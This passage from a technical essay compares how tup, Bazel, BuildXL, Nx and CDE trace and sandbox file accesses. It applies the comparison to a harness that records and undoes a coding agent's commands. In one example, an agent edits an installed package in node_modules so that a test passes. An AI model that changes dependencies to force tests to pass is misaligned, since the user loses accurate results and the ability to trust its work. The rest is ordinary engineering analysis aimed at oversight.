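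Passthrough would also prevent an agent's recorder from receiving writes. The recorder could still record that a command had opened `main.c` for writing, but it could not detect whether the command had changed the file. To find out, it could copy the file before answering the open request and compare the two versions after the command ends. The copy would also give the harness its pre-image, but it would be unnecessary whenever a program opened a file for writing and left it unchanged.

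### Files that tup leaves out

tup ignores some accesses on purpose, and the manual for tup documents them. These omissions make sense for builds, but several would leave serious holes in an agent's record.

By default, tup tracks only files inside the project, so it does not recompile anything when the user installs a new version of gcc. The `updater.full_deps` option extends tracking to the whole system. It needs either root privileges or user namespaces, which ordinary users can create. Locking problems currently prevent it from working with programs that write to files outside the project, such as the compiler cache ccache.

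For an agent, tup's default of recording only changes inside the project would miss changes to the user's own configuration, such as those `git config --global` writes to a file in the home directory. Turning on full tracking would not easily fix this, because tup's version has trouble with commands that write outside the project.

Recording files outside the project also captures changes that nobody wants to undo. The `nm` command in the macOS test had written to `xcrun_db`, a cache in a system directory. Apple's developer tools use it to store the locations of the real programs, and finding them without it takes about 0.18 seconds each time. The error appeared on the first run after the computer started, and in January 2016 Shal confirmed that it was still not fixed. He thought tup should allow the write but not count it as an output. A harness could record such a write and mark it as a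 system cache, so that an undo skips it unless the user asks otherwise.

tup also does not track `.git` or the directories of several other version control systems. If a command writes there, tup prints a warning by default but stores no dependency. This is narrower than fabricate's rule, which ignores every directory whose name begins with a dot.

An agent uses git constantly, so this gap would matter a great deal. If the agent runs `git checkout experiment`, git rewrites some of the project's files and also changes `.git/HEAD`, which stores the current branch. If an undo then restores only the project's files, `experiment` is still the current branch, and git lists every difference between the restored files and that branch as a new edit. If the user commits those edits, they go onto the wrong branch.

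The same omission affects reads. Some builds run `git describe` to put a version number into a program. The Nixpkgs package for *tup* shows that tup's own build does this. The command's output depends on files in `.git`, so a new commit can change it, but tup would not rerun the command for that reason alone.

Users can also exclude files themselves. If a compiler writes `license_file.txt` each time it runs, the user can add `^license_file.txt` to the outputs in the rule, and tup stops reporting it. The exclusion covers reads as well as writes. The manual advises extreme caution, because an exclusion can easily prevent tup from rebuilding something that needs it. A harness might similarly exclude large directories to save space, such as `node_modules`, where JavaScript projects keep their installed packages. But if the agent edits a package there to get a test to pass, an undo won't revert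 the edit. Recording the names of excluded files without their contents would at least show the user that something had changed.

### When tracing works only partly

tup's tracking is weaker on a computer where it has neither user namespaces nor root privileges. The manual calls this a degraded mode, in which commands can see the artificial directory that tup created for them and tup may miss some dependencies. Absolute paths are a likely reason. The command starts in a directory inside the mount, so a relative path like `common/log.h` goes through tup. But the path `/home/ana/project/src/common/log.h` leads to the real file and bypasses the mount. With namespaces or root privileges, tup can make the mount the command's root directory, and then absolute paths go through it too.

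An agent's record in degraded mode could therefore include a change that a script made through a relative path but miss one that the same script made through an absolute path. The user could not tell from the record that a change was missing. tup's `c` flag partly addresses this by making a command fail if full tracking is unavailable. Refusing to run commands would be too strict for many agents, but the harness could label the affected records as incomplete.

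The artificial directory can also change what a command produces. On macOS, a compiler may store the mount's path in a program's debugging information, and the debugger then looks for the source code at a path that no longer exists. This is worse for an agent than for a build tool, because the user expects the agent's commands to behave as they would without a recorder.

Sometimes tup's filesystem does not work at all. Roundy's home directory was on a network drive, and when tup failed there, it left behind a mount that even root could not remove. He eventually traced the fault to a file synchronisation program running on the same directories. He also hesitated to enable a FUSE option that tup needs for full tracking, because he shared the computer with other people. For continuous integration systems without FUSE, tup can write all its commands to a shell script, which builds the project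 with no tracking. A harness without FUSE might have to compare the directory before and after each command instead.

### False reads on macOS

tup can also record too much. On macOS its developers recommend FUSE-T, which avoids the kernel extension that other FUSE implementations for macOS need by presenting the filesystem as a network drive. LoganDark, in *Workaround Fuse-T behavior on macOS*, found that when a program lists a directory under FUSE-T, tup also receives a request for the attributes of every file in it.

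Tup treats such a request as the command checking that file, and so records a dependency. This is usually right, because a command that checks whether a file exists may behave differently if the file appears or disappears. Under FUSE-T, however, a command that only lists a directory appears to depend on everything in it. If one of those files is the output of another command, tup stops with the error "Missing input dependency", even though the listing command never opened the file. LoganDark hit this error while using tup to build tup and proposed a workaround, which is still an open request.

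Other versions of FUSE can also combine the two operations. The kernel can use a request called READDIRPLUS to get a directory listing with attributes included. Kerecsen added an option to a Go FUSE library to turn this feature off, noting that plain listings can be faster because the filesystem does not have to look up each file. The Nixpkgs patch turns off the same feature for tup.

False reads would not affect a simple undo, which depends on the write set, but they would cause trouble if the harness also used reads to work out which later steps depend on an earlier one. Suppose the agent creates `notes.txt` and then runs a command that lists the directory and compiles `main.c`. Under FUSE-T, the record would list `notes.txt` as a dependency of the compilation. If the user undid the creation of that file, the harness might offer to undo the compilation too, or warn about a conflict that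 doesn't exist. A recorder could reduce these errors by storing attribute requests separately from opened files, and by giving less weight to a burst of attribute requests immediately after a directory listing.

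## Bazel and BuildXL: checking a command against its declared files

tup learns what a command reads by observing it, and uses the build rule mainly to order commands and check their outputs. Bazel, a build system that Google developed for its own code and later released, relies much more on the rule. Bazel calls each command an *action*, and the rule has to declare the project files that the action reads and writes. Bazel's sandbox does not discover which files the command touches. It puts only the declared inputs in the command's working directory, and afterwards it keeps only the declared outputs. If an action has ten declared inputs and reads three of them, the sandbox gives no sign of which three. BuildXL, Microsoft's build engine, also starts from declarations, but it observes the command and reports any access that they do not cover.

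Bazel is strict about declarations largely because of caching. It stores an action's outputs under a key computed from the command and its declared inputs, and a team can share this cache. If an undeclared file influenced a result, Bazel could give the wrong result to every developer whose declared inputs matched. According to Bazel's documentation, wiping the shared cache to remove one bad entry is not feasible. Declarations also let Bazel run an action on another machine, because they specify which files to upload.

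### One action on Linux, step by step

Suppose a project uses Bazel to run the script from the `make config` example. The script now takes its output path as an argument, and it deletes `src/config_old.h` only if that file exists. The rule could look like this:

```
genrule(
    name = "config",
    srcs = ["settings.json", "tools/gen_config.py"],
    outs = ["config.h"],
    cmd = "python3 tools/gen_config.py $@",
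)
```

The rule declares two inputs and one output. Bazel replaces `$@` with a path for `config.h` inside a directory called `bazel-out`.

Bazel first creates a new working directory for the action, the *execroot*, and fills it with symbolic links to the declared inputs:

```
execroot/
    settings.json         -> the real settings.json
    tools/gen_config.py   -> the real gen_config.py
    bazel-out/.../        (empty, for config.h)
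```

Bazel then starts the command in new Linux namespaces. The user namespace lets an ordinary account set up the others. The mount namespace gives the command its own view of the mounted filesystems, in which Bazel makes everything read-only except the sandbox directory. The process namespace hides other programs from the command and lets Bazel reliably kill everything the command started, including background processes. Bazel can optionally use the network namespace to cut off network access.

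When the script runs, it finds `python3` in its usual place because the rest of the computer's files are still readable. It looks for `settings.local.json` but doesn't find it, even if the user has that file in the project, because the rule does not declare it. So the script reads `settings.json` and writes `config.h`. It doesn't find `src/config_old.h` either, so it deletes nothing.

When the command ends, Bazel moves `config.h` to the execroot that all the project's actions share and deletes the sandbox directory. If the script also wrote a log file there, Bazel deletes it without a warning, whereas tup would have stopped with an error at that write. The `--sandbox_debug` flag makes Bazel keep the directory so that a developer can inspect the leftover files. Bazel's documentation recommends the flag only for active debugging, because the kept directories gradually fill the disk.

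VirtusLab's *2.3.2 Sandboxing*, part of a guide to Bazel, shows the same pattern for a compile action, which returns only an object file, `foo.o`, and a list of headers, `foo.d`. Bazel generally doesn't observe which files a command reads, but for C and C++ it reads this list and reports any headers that the rule should have declared. The list comes from the compiler rather than the sandbox, so it doesn't record missing headers, a limitation Shal described.

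Tup would record the negative dependency on `settings.local.json` as a ghost node. Bazel's sandbox makes this record unnecessary, because creating the file later can't change the result as long as the rule doesn't declare it. But the user gets no warning that the build ignores their local settings, because an undeclared input causes an error only if the command fails without it.

### Linux, macOS and the process wrapper

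Bazel calls the method it uses to run an action a strategy. Four of them run commands on the user's own machine:

| Strategy | Working directory | Files elsewhere on the computer | Undeclared output files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `local` | the shared execroot | readable and writable | stay in the execroot |
| `processwrapper-sandbox` | a private tree of links | readable and writable | Bazel deletes them with the tree |
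| `linux-sandbox` | a private tree of links | readable, but read-only except for a few paths | Bazel deletes them with the tree |
| `darwin-sandbox` (macOS) | a private tree of links | readable, and writable only in certain directories | Bazel deletes them with the tree |

The process wrapper works on any POSIX system because it needs no special kernel features. The macOS variant restricts the command with Apple's `sandbox-exec` tool. According to VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges*, the variant's rules first forbid all writes and then allow them in the sandbox and in some temporary, cache, log and developer directories.

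The variants differ most when a command changes one of its inputs. VirtusLab's *5.8.1 Symlink Forests* points out that a symbolic link doesn't limit access, since a program can follow it to the real file. If the script opens `settings.json` and writes to it under the process wrapper, the write follows the link and changes the user's own file. Under `linux-sandbox`, the same write fails because the real file is on a read-only mount. GNU `sed -i` instead writes a new file and renames it over the old name. This replaces the link in the sandbox and leaves the user's file unchanged, and Bazel deletes the edited version with the rest of the sandbox.

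When the expected sandbox variant cannot run, Bazel silently falls back to the process wrapper, or to `local` if no sandbox works at all. `linux-sandbox` usually fails in an ordinary Docker container, which already uses namespaces and does not let Bazel create more. The nodes of Google's Kubernetes service and some Debian and Ubuntu systems can also block namespaces. On macOS, `sandbox-exec` cannot run inside a process that is already in a sandbox.

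A user can prevent this by requesting `linux-sandbox` by name, which makes Bazel stop at the start of the build if that strategy is unavailable. The more general setting `sandboxed` rules out `local` but still permits the process wrapper. VirtusLab recommends identifying which variant ran before drawing conclusions from a build. The variant would also matter for a harness, because many agents run in containers. A record made under the process wrapper could miss a change to the user's files that `linux-sandbox` would have prevented.

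### What became of sandboxfs

Creating a link for each input is slow when an action has thousands of inputs, so Bazel used to offer *sandboxfs* as an alternative. Sandboxfs is a FUSE filesystem that presents files and directories from the computer as a virtual tree with any layout. Bazel could describe the tree to sandboxfs and have it appear at once, instead of creating the links.

The drawback of sandboxfs was the FUSE overhead that Shal measured with tup. Sandboxfs would save time for an action that reads only a few of its thousands of inputs, but the overhead might exceed the savings if the action reads or writes a lot of data.

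Bazel's *Sandboxing* page for version 6.5 still covered installing sandboxfs. Support seems to have ended with Bazel 7, and the current documentation doesn't mention it. VirtusLab's *5.8 Sandboxing* presents designs of this kind as historical. sandboxfs received the same kinds of file request that tup uses to find dependencies, but Bazel used it only to arrange inputs, so Bazel didn't lose a record of accesses by dropping it.

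### Undeclared files that still affect a build

Even when the Linux sandbox works fully, an action can read any file on the computer by its absolute path. The example depends on this, since nobody declared `/usr/bin/python3`. Upgrading Python doesn't make Bazel rerun the script, even though the new version might produce a different header. tup has the same gap by default.

Links can also lead to undeclared project files. When Python starts a script through a symbolic link, it resolves the link and looks for the script's modules in the real file's directory. If `gen_config.py` imports `tools/helpers.py`, Python finds the real file even though the rule doesn't list it. The build succeeds, and Bazel doesn't rerun the action when `helpers.py` changes.

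Some paths outside the sandbox are writable. On macOS these include the cache directories, and on Linux a user can add a directory with `--sandbox_writable_path`. Bazel doesn't record what a command writes there. For caches, this is close to what Shal wanted for Apple's `xcrun_db`. But a tool's cache can carry information from one action to the next without either rule declaring it.

Some actions run without a sandbox. If the system setup prevents a rule from running in the sandbox, Bazel's documentation suggests switching that kind of rule to `local`. VirtusLab treats a local run as a useful test for a hidden dependency, but not as a production fix. If an action fails in the sandbox and succeeds outside it, it may need a file that nobody declared. Leaving it on `local` removes the error without declaring the file.

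*Persistent workers* are another gap in Bazel's isolation. Starting a Java compiler for every action is slow, so Bazel can keep one compiler process running and send it many actions in turn. The process also keeps its caches in memory, which helps because a fresh sandbox otherwise makes the tool's caches useless. But the worker may still hold information from a file that an earlier action declared and the current one doesn't, and changing the sandbox's links can't remove that information from memory.

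A worker runs in Bazel's generic sandbox only if the user passes `--worker_sandboxing`, or if Bazel is running the action both locally and remotely and using whichever finishes first. Some workers, called multiplex workers, process several actions at the same time, and their developers have to add support before Bazel can sandbox them. When one process serves many commands, it is also harder for a recorder to match each file access to the command that caused it, a problem that BuildFS addresses.

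The sandbox adds little overhead on Linux. According to Bazel's documentation, the slowdown is rarely more than a few per cent, though it depends on the build and the operating system. Most of it comes from creating and deleting directories, which Bazel can reduce by reusing them. Unlike strace or FUSE, the sandbox doesn't pause the command each time it accesses a file.

### How BuildXL observes a command on Windows

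Microsoft built BuildXL for its own large projects. It calls a unit of work in the build a *pip*, and one common kind of pip is a process together with any child processes it starts. As Microsoft (2018) describes, the Windows version observes a process by starting it suspended, inserting its own code, and redirecting many Windows file-access functions to that code. It does the same for child processes, even when a 32-bit program starts a 64-bit one. The method is based on Detours, an existing Microsoft library for redirecting function calls.

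This is the Windows counterpart of library interposition, but static linking is much less of a problem there. jyn's *build system tradeoffs* explains that Windows doesn't offer programs a stable set of system calls, so they have to go through Microsoft's libraries. A program that contains its own copy of the C library therefore still calls functions that BuildXL can redirect.

BuildXL's code reports file reads, writes, opens and closes, as well as directory listings and *file probes*, which test whether a file exists. It would therefore report two dependencies that fabricate loses: the failed search for `settings.local.json` and the directory listing in Haggerty's `*.o` example.

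While a command runs, BuildXL can block access to certain paths, such as a file that another pip created, if the rule declares no dependency on that pip. This keeps the command from reading a file that might not be ready. After the command ends, BuildXL compares the recorded accesses with the rules and reports violations. BuildXL can therefore name an undeclared file, whereas Bazel would leave it out of the directory and let the command fail or continue without it.

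Microsoft put the overhead at 1–5% of a process's running time but does not describe the test behind that figure, so it is hard to compare with others. It is still far below the slowdown that Waf's developer measured with strace. That was a different build on a different operating system, but the mechanism probably explains much of the gap, because Detours runs its extra code inside the observed process and doesn't have to stop it at each call.

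### macOS and Linux

On macOS, Microsoft first combined function interposition with KAuth, a kernel interface for approving file operations. BuildXL missed some operations because interposition skipped processes that macOS protects and KAuth cached some decisions. The next version used a kernel extension that also connected to the system behind Apple's app sandbox. It observed every read, write, probe and directory listing, but made processes 15–40% slower. BuildXL's *Merged PR 781723* removed code for the macOS sandbox, and by June 2024 Microsoft listed only Windows and Ubuntu as supported.

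On Linux, BuildXL adopted library interposition, which tup had abandoned. Milicevic (2022) acknowledges in *Merged PR 678857* that the method works only for dynamically linked programs. He says these are the vast majority of Linux executables, but gives no count and no figure for the slowdown.

Microsoft later added a ptrace sandbox on Linux, and *Merged PR 776479* (Gunasekara, March 2024) extended it to report each process's command line. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, also uses a sandbox, which keeps package builds from changing the live system. It inserts a library through `LD_PRELOAD` for most programs and uses ptrace for static programs and for those that run with their owner's privileges. Shal had decided against splitting programs between the two methods in tup, but Microsoft and Gentoo evidently found the split worth the extra upkeep. It limits ptrace's slowdown to a small share of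 the programs.

The inserted library needs regular updates even for dynamically linked programs. For example, the `copy_file_range` call copies data from one open file to another inside the kernel, so a program can fill a whole file without calling `write`. In October 2022, *Merged PR 684087* (Narasamdya, 2022) added an interception for it after the call had stopped working between files on different filesystems.

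BuildXL also misses the start of some processes. According to its commit log for June 2024, this is because the library cannot intercept `clone3`, a call that fabricate misses too. A recorder that misses the start of a process may be unable to connect that process's file accesses to the command that caused them.

No published figure shows what share of file accesses BuildXL misses, and the available numbers are about scale. According to Microsoft's 2024 description, BuildXL runs more than 150,000 builds a day inside the company, with as many as half a million process executions in one build. This is good evidence that developers can tolerate the overhead, but weaker evidence that BuildXL catches every access, because a missed read does no visible harm until the file changes.

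*DetouredNodeLauncher.cs*, part of Microsoft's build tool MSBuild, uses BuildXL's code to report the file accesses of build processes. In 2019 Bazel's *Sandboxing on Windows* proposed a student project to build Bazel a Windows sandbox on the same code, but Bazel's current sandboxing documentation describes only the Linux, macOS and process-wrapper variants.

### Declaring files or tracing them

jyn, who works on the build system of the Rust compiler, compares builds that enforce declarations with builds that trace file access. Both try to find every dependency. With enforced declarations, a build tool can determine in advance which tests a change affects, and a new developer can download results that colleagues have already built. The cost is that somebody has to write the declarations, which jyn describes as a ton of work.

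Tracing saves that work, but the tool may have to run a command several times if it turns out to need a file that another command hasn't produced yet. A trace also doesn't distinguish the files a programmer chose to depend on from those that came in through other modules, which makes error messages less helpful. jyn concludes that tracing is good for generating a build graph, the map of which commands depend on which files, but should not replace the graph when the build runs.

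jyn suggests combining the two, because a trace can reveal mistakes that a sandbox hides. It can catch a command that writes undeclared files, overwrites source files or uses an input that belongs to another rule. In BuildXL, Mera (2022), in *Track source rewrites on Linux*, added the same special report for overwritten source files that Windows already had.

Nx, a build tool used mainly for JavaScript projects, can run such a check without blocking anything. In an earlier description of the feature, Nx monitored the files each task read and wrote and flagged any that the task hadn't declared. If a task writes to an undeclared directory, Nx doesn't cache that directory, so it is missing when a later build restores the task's results. Nx now offers a warning mode, which lets the task finish and then shows the violations, and a strict mode, which makes the task fail immediately.

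Most of jyn's objections to tracing, like Waf's point about the order of commands, matter little to an agent's harness, which has no build to plan. The objection to declarations is much stronger for an agent than for a build, because a developer writes a build rule once and uses it thousands of times, while an agent may run a shell command only once.

### Using a private output tree for an agent

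A harness that copied Bazel's sandbox exactly would discard the agent's work. For example, when an agent runs `npm install` to add a package, the command rewrites `package-lock.json` and puts hundreds of files into `node_modules`. Nobody declared these files as outputs, so Bazel's method would delete them all, and the agent's next command would fail because the package was missing.

The harness could have the model declare a command's outputs before running it, but the model often can't predict them. If it omitted `package-lock.json`, the harness would keep the new package but lose the matching change to the lock file, leaving the project in a state that the command never produced.

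The private directory is useful even without declared files. Bazel gives each action its own directory to write in, so any new file there must have come from that action. A harness could do the same for each command but keep every file instead of only the declared outputs. It could then list the command's net changes without tracing system calls, and statically linked programs would need no special treatment. As with tup's mount, the user's own edits would stay out of the record.

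Bazel's tree of links would be a poor way to do this, because a write can pass through a link to the original file. An *overlay filesystem* works better. It presents a read-only lower layer and a writable upper layer as one directory. When a command changes a file, the new version goes into the upper layer and the old one stays in the lower. After `make config`, the upper layer would hold the new `src/config.h` and a marker showing that the command deleted `src/config_old.h`. The lower layer would still hold the pre-images of both.

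The list would miss whatever a comparison of the directory before and after the command misses. It can also include unchanged files, because Linux copies a file into the upper layer when a program opens it for writing, even if the program writes nothing. To exclude these files, the harness would have to compare the contents of the two versions.

An overlay can also change how a command behaves. The fault that Narasamdya fixed, for example, was in AnyBuild, a Microsoft system that runs build work on other machines. AnyBuild kept existing files in a lower layer and new ones in an upper layer on a different filesystem, so `copy_file_range` failed between them. An agent that met an error like this might start changing the project's code to fix a problem caused only by the recorder.

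Background processes are harder to fit into this scheme. Bazel kills any process still running when an action ends, which is right for a compiler. But an agent often starts a web server in one command and tests it in the next, so killing the server would make the test fail. If the harness leaves the server running, the server can keep writing to the first command's tree after the harness has listed the changes. The harness would then have to keep that tree open and label its list as unfinished.

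Files outside the private tree could stay read-only, as they do under `linux-sandbox`. A command like `git config --global` would then fail visibly instead of making an unrecorded change in the home directory. But the user may have asked for that change, so the harness would need a way to allow it and to save the old file first. Devin's *Sandbox* describes a similar boundary for an existing coding agent. When the user switches it on, the agent's commands can write only to the workspace and to any other paths the user has allowed. The boundary does not by itself list the changes inside the workspace or keep the old versions.

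### Using BuildXL's reports for an agent

BuildXL's method doesn't need a private tree. A harness that allowed and recorded every access wouldn't need declarations, and the command would work directly on the user's files. Its record would include reads and file probes, which an overlay can't supply. The harness could use them to warn that undoing one step would affect a later one, as with the restored `settings.local.json`.

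To undo a change, the harness would also need the file's pre-image. BuildXL's interception code already runs before the real file operation, which lets it block the operation. A harness could copy the file at that point and then let the operation continue. BuildXL reports an overwritten source file as a sign of a faulty build, but for an agent the same report would mark an ordinary edit that needs a pre-image.

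On Linux, such a recorder would use the inserted library and so miss file accesses by statically linked programs, which include many developer tools written in Go. The ptrace sandbox could record those accesses but would make commands slower. Alternatively, a harness could get its list of changes from an overlay and use the inserted library only to record reads, where a missed access matters less.

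Declarations could still have a small role as predictions. Before running the tests, the model might list `coverage/` as the only directory they should write to. If they also changed `src/config.h`, the harness could keep the change and point it out to the user, much as Nx does in warning mode. A wrong prediction would then distract the user briefly, but no work would be lost. It is unclear whether models predict well enough for such warnings to be worth reading, and users would soon ignore them if the harness warned about every cache file.

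## CDE: copying every file a program touches

CDE (Code, Data and Environment) is a reproducibility packager that Philip Guo, then at Stanford University, released in November 2010. It runs a Linux program under ptrace and copies each file the program touches into a package, which another Linux machine can run without installing anything. Fabricate, tup and BuildXL record which files a command accesses, but they don't save what those files contained before the command changed them. CDE saves file contents, which an undo also needs, so it looks close to what an agent's harness requires. Whether its copies would work as pre-images depends on when and how CDE makes them.

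### One call, from packing to running

Guo, in *CDE*, a 2011 paper, uses the example of a system administrator called Alice. She has a Python script that finds anomalies in network logs, and she wants her colleague Bob to run it. The script loads a compiled module, `/usr/lib/logutils.so`, which Bob doesn't have. Alice puts `cde` in front of her usual command:

```
cde python detect_anomalies.py net.log
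```

Guo and Engler, in *CDE*, a shorter paper from the same year, give the details of each step. When Python opens the module on Alice's machine:

1. Python asks the kernel to open `/usr/lib/logutils.so`, and the kernel opens it.
2. Before the call returns to Python, ptrace stops the process, and `cde` checks the return value to see whether the file exists.
3. It does, so `cde` creates the directory `cde-package/cde-root/usr/lib/` and puts a copy of the module there.
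4. Python continues, using the original file.

Alice sends the package to Bob, who runs the same command with `cde-exec` in front. When Python opens the module on his machine:

1. ptrace stops the process before the kernel carries out the call.
2. `cde-exec` writes the path of the packaged module into a 16 KB block of memory that it shares with the process.
3. The call passes its path as a pointer, held in a processor register. `cde-exec` changes the register to point to the shared block.
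4. The kernel opens the packaged module and returns a file descriptor to Python as usual.

An early prototype, Debian's *cde-exec.c*, redirects requests for a few fixed filenames, such as from `infile.txt` to `infile2.txt`. The full version also hides the package's location. When the program looks up its current directory, `cde-exec` removes everything up to and including `cde-root` from the result, so the program receives the path as it was on Alice's machine.

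CDE intercepts 48 system calls, including `unlink`, `truncate`, `renameat` and `fchdir`, all of which fabricate ignores. But the list dates from 2011 and lacks newer calls such as `openat2` and `clone3`.

A harness could stage changes by rewriting paths so that a command writes to a private copy of the project. This needs neither root privileges nor namespaces, so it might work in some containers where Bazel's Linux sandbox fails. But if the harness's list of system calls to rewrite left one out, that call would keep its original path and change the user's real file.

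### Copying symbolic links

A packager can't always replace a symbolic link with a copy of the file it leads to. On Guo's Fedora machine, the command `java` went through two links:

```
/usr/bin/java
  -> /etc/alternatives/java
  -> /usr/lib/jvm/jre-1.6.0-openjdk/bin/java
```

The directory `jre-1.6.0-openjdk` was also a link, to a directory with a longer version number. Java looks for its standard libraries relative to the location of its own executable. If CDE put a plain copy at `cde-root/usr/bin/java`, Java would look for the libraries in the wrong place and fail to start.

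Guo therefore wrote a copying library called OKAPI (pronounced "oh-copy"), which recreates every link and directory on the way to a file. Copying one file can create more than a dozen links and directories. OKAPI also rewrites absolute paths in links as relative ones. The first link above becomes `../../etc/alternatives/java`, because the original path would lead out of the package to whatever is at that location on Bob's machine.

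A harness also has to save links, but without rewriting their paths. Suppose an agent's deployment script changes the link `current` from `/srv/app/v1` to `/srv/app/v2`. The pre-image is the text `/srv/app/v1`. A copy of the files in that directory wouldn't show where the link used to point, and a rewritten path would be wrong once the harness restored the link to its original location.

### Names of missing files

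While packing, `cde` copies a file only if the return value shows that it exists, so a package contains no list of failed lookups. By default, CDE doesn't need one, because `cde-exec` sends lookups into the package, where a file that was missing on Alice's machine is also missing.

This protection disappears in what Guo calls seamless execution mode, which lets Bob run Alice's script on his own logs without moving them into the package. In this mode `cde-exec` redirects a path only if the package contains that file. Suppose Alice's script looked for `/etc/anomalies.conf`, didn't find it and used its default settings. If Bob has a file with that name, the script will read it and may produce different results. A list of negative dependencies would let `cde-exec` hide such files from the script.

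CDE does keep such a list in streaming mode, which the *cde-exec(1)* man page on linuxmanpag.es describes only as "Streaming mode (ooh, mysterious!)". In this mode, the user connects over the network to the filesystem of a machine that already has the program installed, instead of using a package. `cde-exec` copies each file into a local cache when the program first accesses it.

Besides caching files that exist, CDE saves the names of missing files and sends later lookups for them to the local cache, where they fail quickly. Otherwise, every failed search for a library would go back to the remote machine each time the program started.

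tup's ghost nodes contain the same kind of information, but tup uses them to notice when a missing file appears. In CDE's streaming mode, as Guo describes it, the program would continue not to find the file even after an administrator installed it on the remote machine. A harness that wants to warn about conflicts would have to use its list as tup does.

### When CDE makes the copy

Guo and Engler state that `cde` copies a file after the kernel has finished the system call. This works for a library that the program only reads, but if the script behind `make config` opens `src/config.h` with `O_TRUNC`, the call erases the header's old contents before `cde` can copy them.

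The way CDE copies files causes a second problem. Debian's *okapi.c* first tries to create a *hard link*, which is a second name for the same file. It copies the contents only if that fails, for example because the package is on a different filesystem. A hard link is quick to create and takes almost no space, but a process can change the contents through any of the file's names, as IBM's *Linking for programmers* explains. If the script writes to `src/config.h`, the version in the package also changes. OKAPI's code contains a to-do comment about telling users about the hard links.

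CDE also repeats renames and deletions inside the package. If the script deletes `src/config_old.h`, `cde` deletes the packaged version too.

Together, these rules determine what the package would contain after a command changes an existing file. The table assumes that the package did not contain the file before the change began:

| What the command does | If CDE made a hard link | If CDE made a real copy |
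|---|---|---|
| opens the file with `O_TRUNC` and writes to it | new contents | an empty file |
| opens the file without truncating it and writes to it | new contents | old contents |
| writes a new file and renames it over the old one | new contents | an empty file |
| deletes the file | nothing | nothing |

The third row has an empty file because `cde` copies the new file as soon as the command creates it, and OKAPI doesn't replace a file that is already in the package.

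Only one of these outcomes gives a harness a usable pre-image. A real copy can also survive truncation if the program accessed the file earlier in the run, since even a `stat` call makes CDE copy it. But a harness can't rely on commands to make their calls in that order.

The timing is harmless for most packages, because the files a program overwrites are usually outputs that Bob's run will produce again. It matters if a program updates its own input. For example, if Alice's script added each day's count to a running total in a file, a hard link would give Bob her final total, so his first run would start from the wrong number.

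A recorder could fix the timing without a new tracing method. ptrace can stop a process before and after each system call, and `cde-exec` already acts at the first stop. Another early prototype, Debian's *cde.c*, reads the flags of an `open()` call at the first stop but waits until the second to link or copy the file. A harness could copy the file, rather than link it, at the first stop whenever the flags request write access or truncation. This would preserve the old contents no matter how the program later wrote to the file, even through memory mapping, which produces no `write` calls to trace.

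When a program deletes a file or replaces it by renaming another file over it, a hard link made at the first stop would usually be enough to preserve the old version, because these operations remove a name and leave the contents alone. The harness would have to keep that link afterwards, whereas CDE repeats the deletion or rename in its package, which discards the old version.

CDE handles `chmod` after the kernel has changed a file's permissions, so neither a hard link nor a copy made at that point preserves the old ones.

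OKAPI's error handling would also be dangerous in an undo feature. If OKAPI can't read a file that it needs to copy, it prints a warning and creates an empty file in the package. If a harness did the same and later restored the empty file, it would erase the user's data. The harness should instead record that it has no pre-image of the file.

### What packing costs

Guo measured how much CDE slows a program while packing it and while running it from the package. The packing figures are the better guide for a recorder, because while packing, `cde` has to save files as well as stop the program.

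Packing added 0 to 5% to the running time of the 29 programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite. These programs mostly calculate and make few system calls. Guo ran each test three times on a Dell machine with a 2.67 GHz Intel Xeon processor and Ubuntu 10.04.

He then tested commands that use files more heavily, on a Dell desktop with a 2 GHz Intel processor and 32-bit Ubuntu 8.04. These figures are averages of five runs:

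| Command | Time without CDE | Slowdown when packing | Slowdown when run from the package | System calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADM, genetic algorithm | 4,187 s | 0% | 0% | 19 |
| Klee, bug finder | 7.9 s | 31% | 2% | 260 |
| PADS, inferring a data format | 18.6 s | 3% | 1% | 478 |
| GADM, drawing plots | 7.2 s | 8% | 2% | 544 |
| GADM, compiling C++ | 8.5 s | 17% | 5% | 1,459 |
| Saturn, regression tests | 222.7 s | 18% | 18% | 6,477 |
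| PADS, compiler | 1.7 s | 59% | 28% | 6,969 |
| Google Earth, startup | 12.5 s | 65% | 19% | 7,938 |

The slowdowns of 3% or less in this table were not statistically significant.

Saturn slowed down equally in both phases, so stopping the program probably accounts for nearly all of its overhead. Dividing the extra time by the number of calls gives about 28 microseconds per call. Klee made few calls, but packing slowed it by 31%, or about 2.4 seconds. Guo attributes the extra overhead of packing to creating directories and copying files. This overhead is proportionally largest for short commands, because a program like Klee loads its libraries once, however long it runs.

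A harness that saved only the files a command was about to change would avoid most of this copying, since it could skip the program's libraries. But it would need real copies of files that a command changes in place, and copying a large file can take much longer than hard-linking it. The table can't show which effect would be larger for a typical agent.

Guo calls the experiments informal and says they show typical behavior rather than the worst case. He had not tested programs that make tens or hundreds of thousands of system calls per second, and he expected those to slow down more. Guo and Engler had heard of ptrace slowing programs tenfold or more but had not run a stress test either.

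The measurements are also old, and tracers can now avoid some of the overhead. Debian's strace manual page lists an option, `--seccomp-bpf`, that makes the kernel stop a program only at the system calls the user chose to trace. A recorder that used the same kernel feature could let reads and writes run without interruption.

ptrace has another cost that a faster tracer wouldn't remove. According to Guo and Engler, a process that CDE is tracing can't itself trace another process, so debuggers don't work under CDE. A coding agent might well run the debugger `gdb` to investigate a crash. The harness would then have to switch off its recorder for that command and mark the record as incomplete.

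### Executed paths only

To test whether packages worked on other systems, Guo ran 16 of them on six Linux distributions released between 2006 and 2010. Users had created most of the packages, and none came from the test machine. Of the 96 combinations, 95 worked. A virtual reality program failed on Fedora Core 8 because of a known problem with graphics drivers. Guo and Engler report the same failure but 108 combinations, because they counted the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of two packages separately.

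Guo counted a run as a success if the program appeared to work correctly. Programs without a user interface had to produce identical output on every distribution. For comparison, he tried Google Earth's official installer, which failed to produce a working program on four of the six distributions. The CDE package worked on all six.

This result is also indirect evidence that ptrace finds the files a program reads. If CDE had missed an essential library, the program would normally have failed on a fresh system. But the test would not reveal a missed file that the program could run without, and it is little evidence that CDE catches every write.

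Guo and Engler also compared CDE, which watches programs as they run, with a method that searches executables and libraries for the names of other libraries. The search found fewer libraries than CDE in 12 of the 16 packages. For `graph-tool`, a Python module for analyzing graphs, it found 9 of the 149 libraries.

CDE's main weakness is that it packages only the files a program used while `cde` was tracing it. For example, Firefox loads the Flash plug-in only when the user visits a page with a Flash animation. If Alice doesn't visit such a page while packing Firefox, the plug-in won't be in the package, and Flash won't work for Bob. No tool can find every file a program might need, because a program can compute a file's name while it runs.

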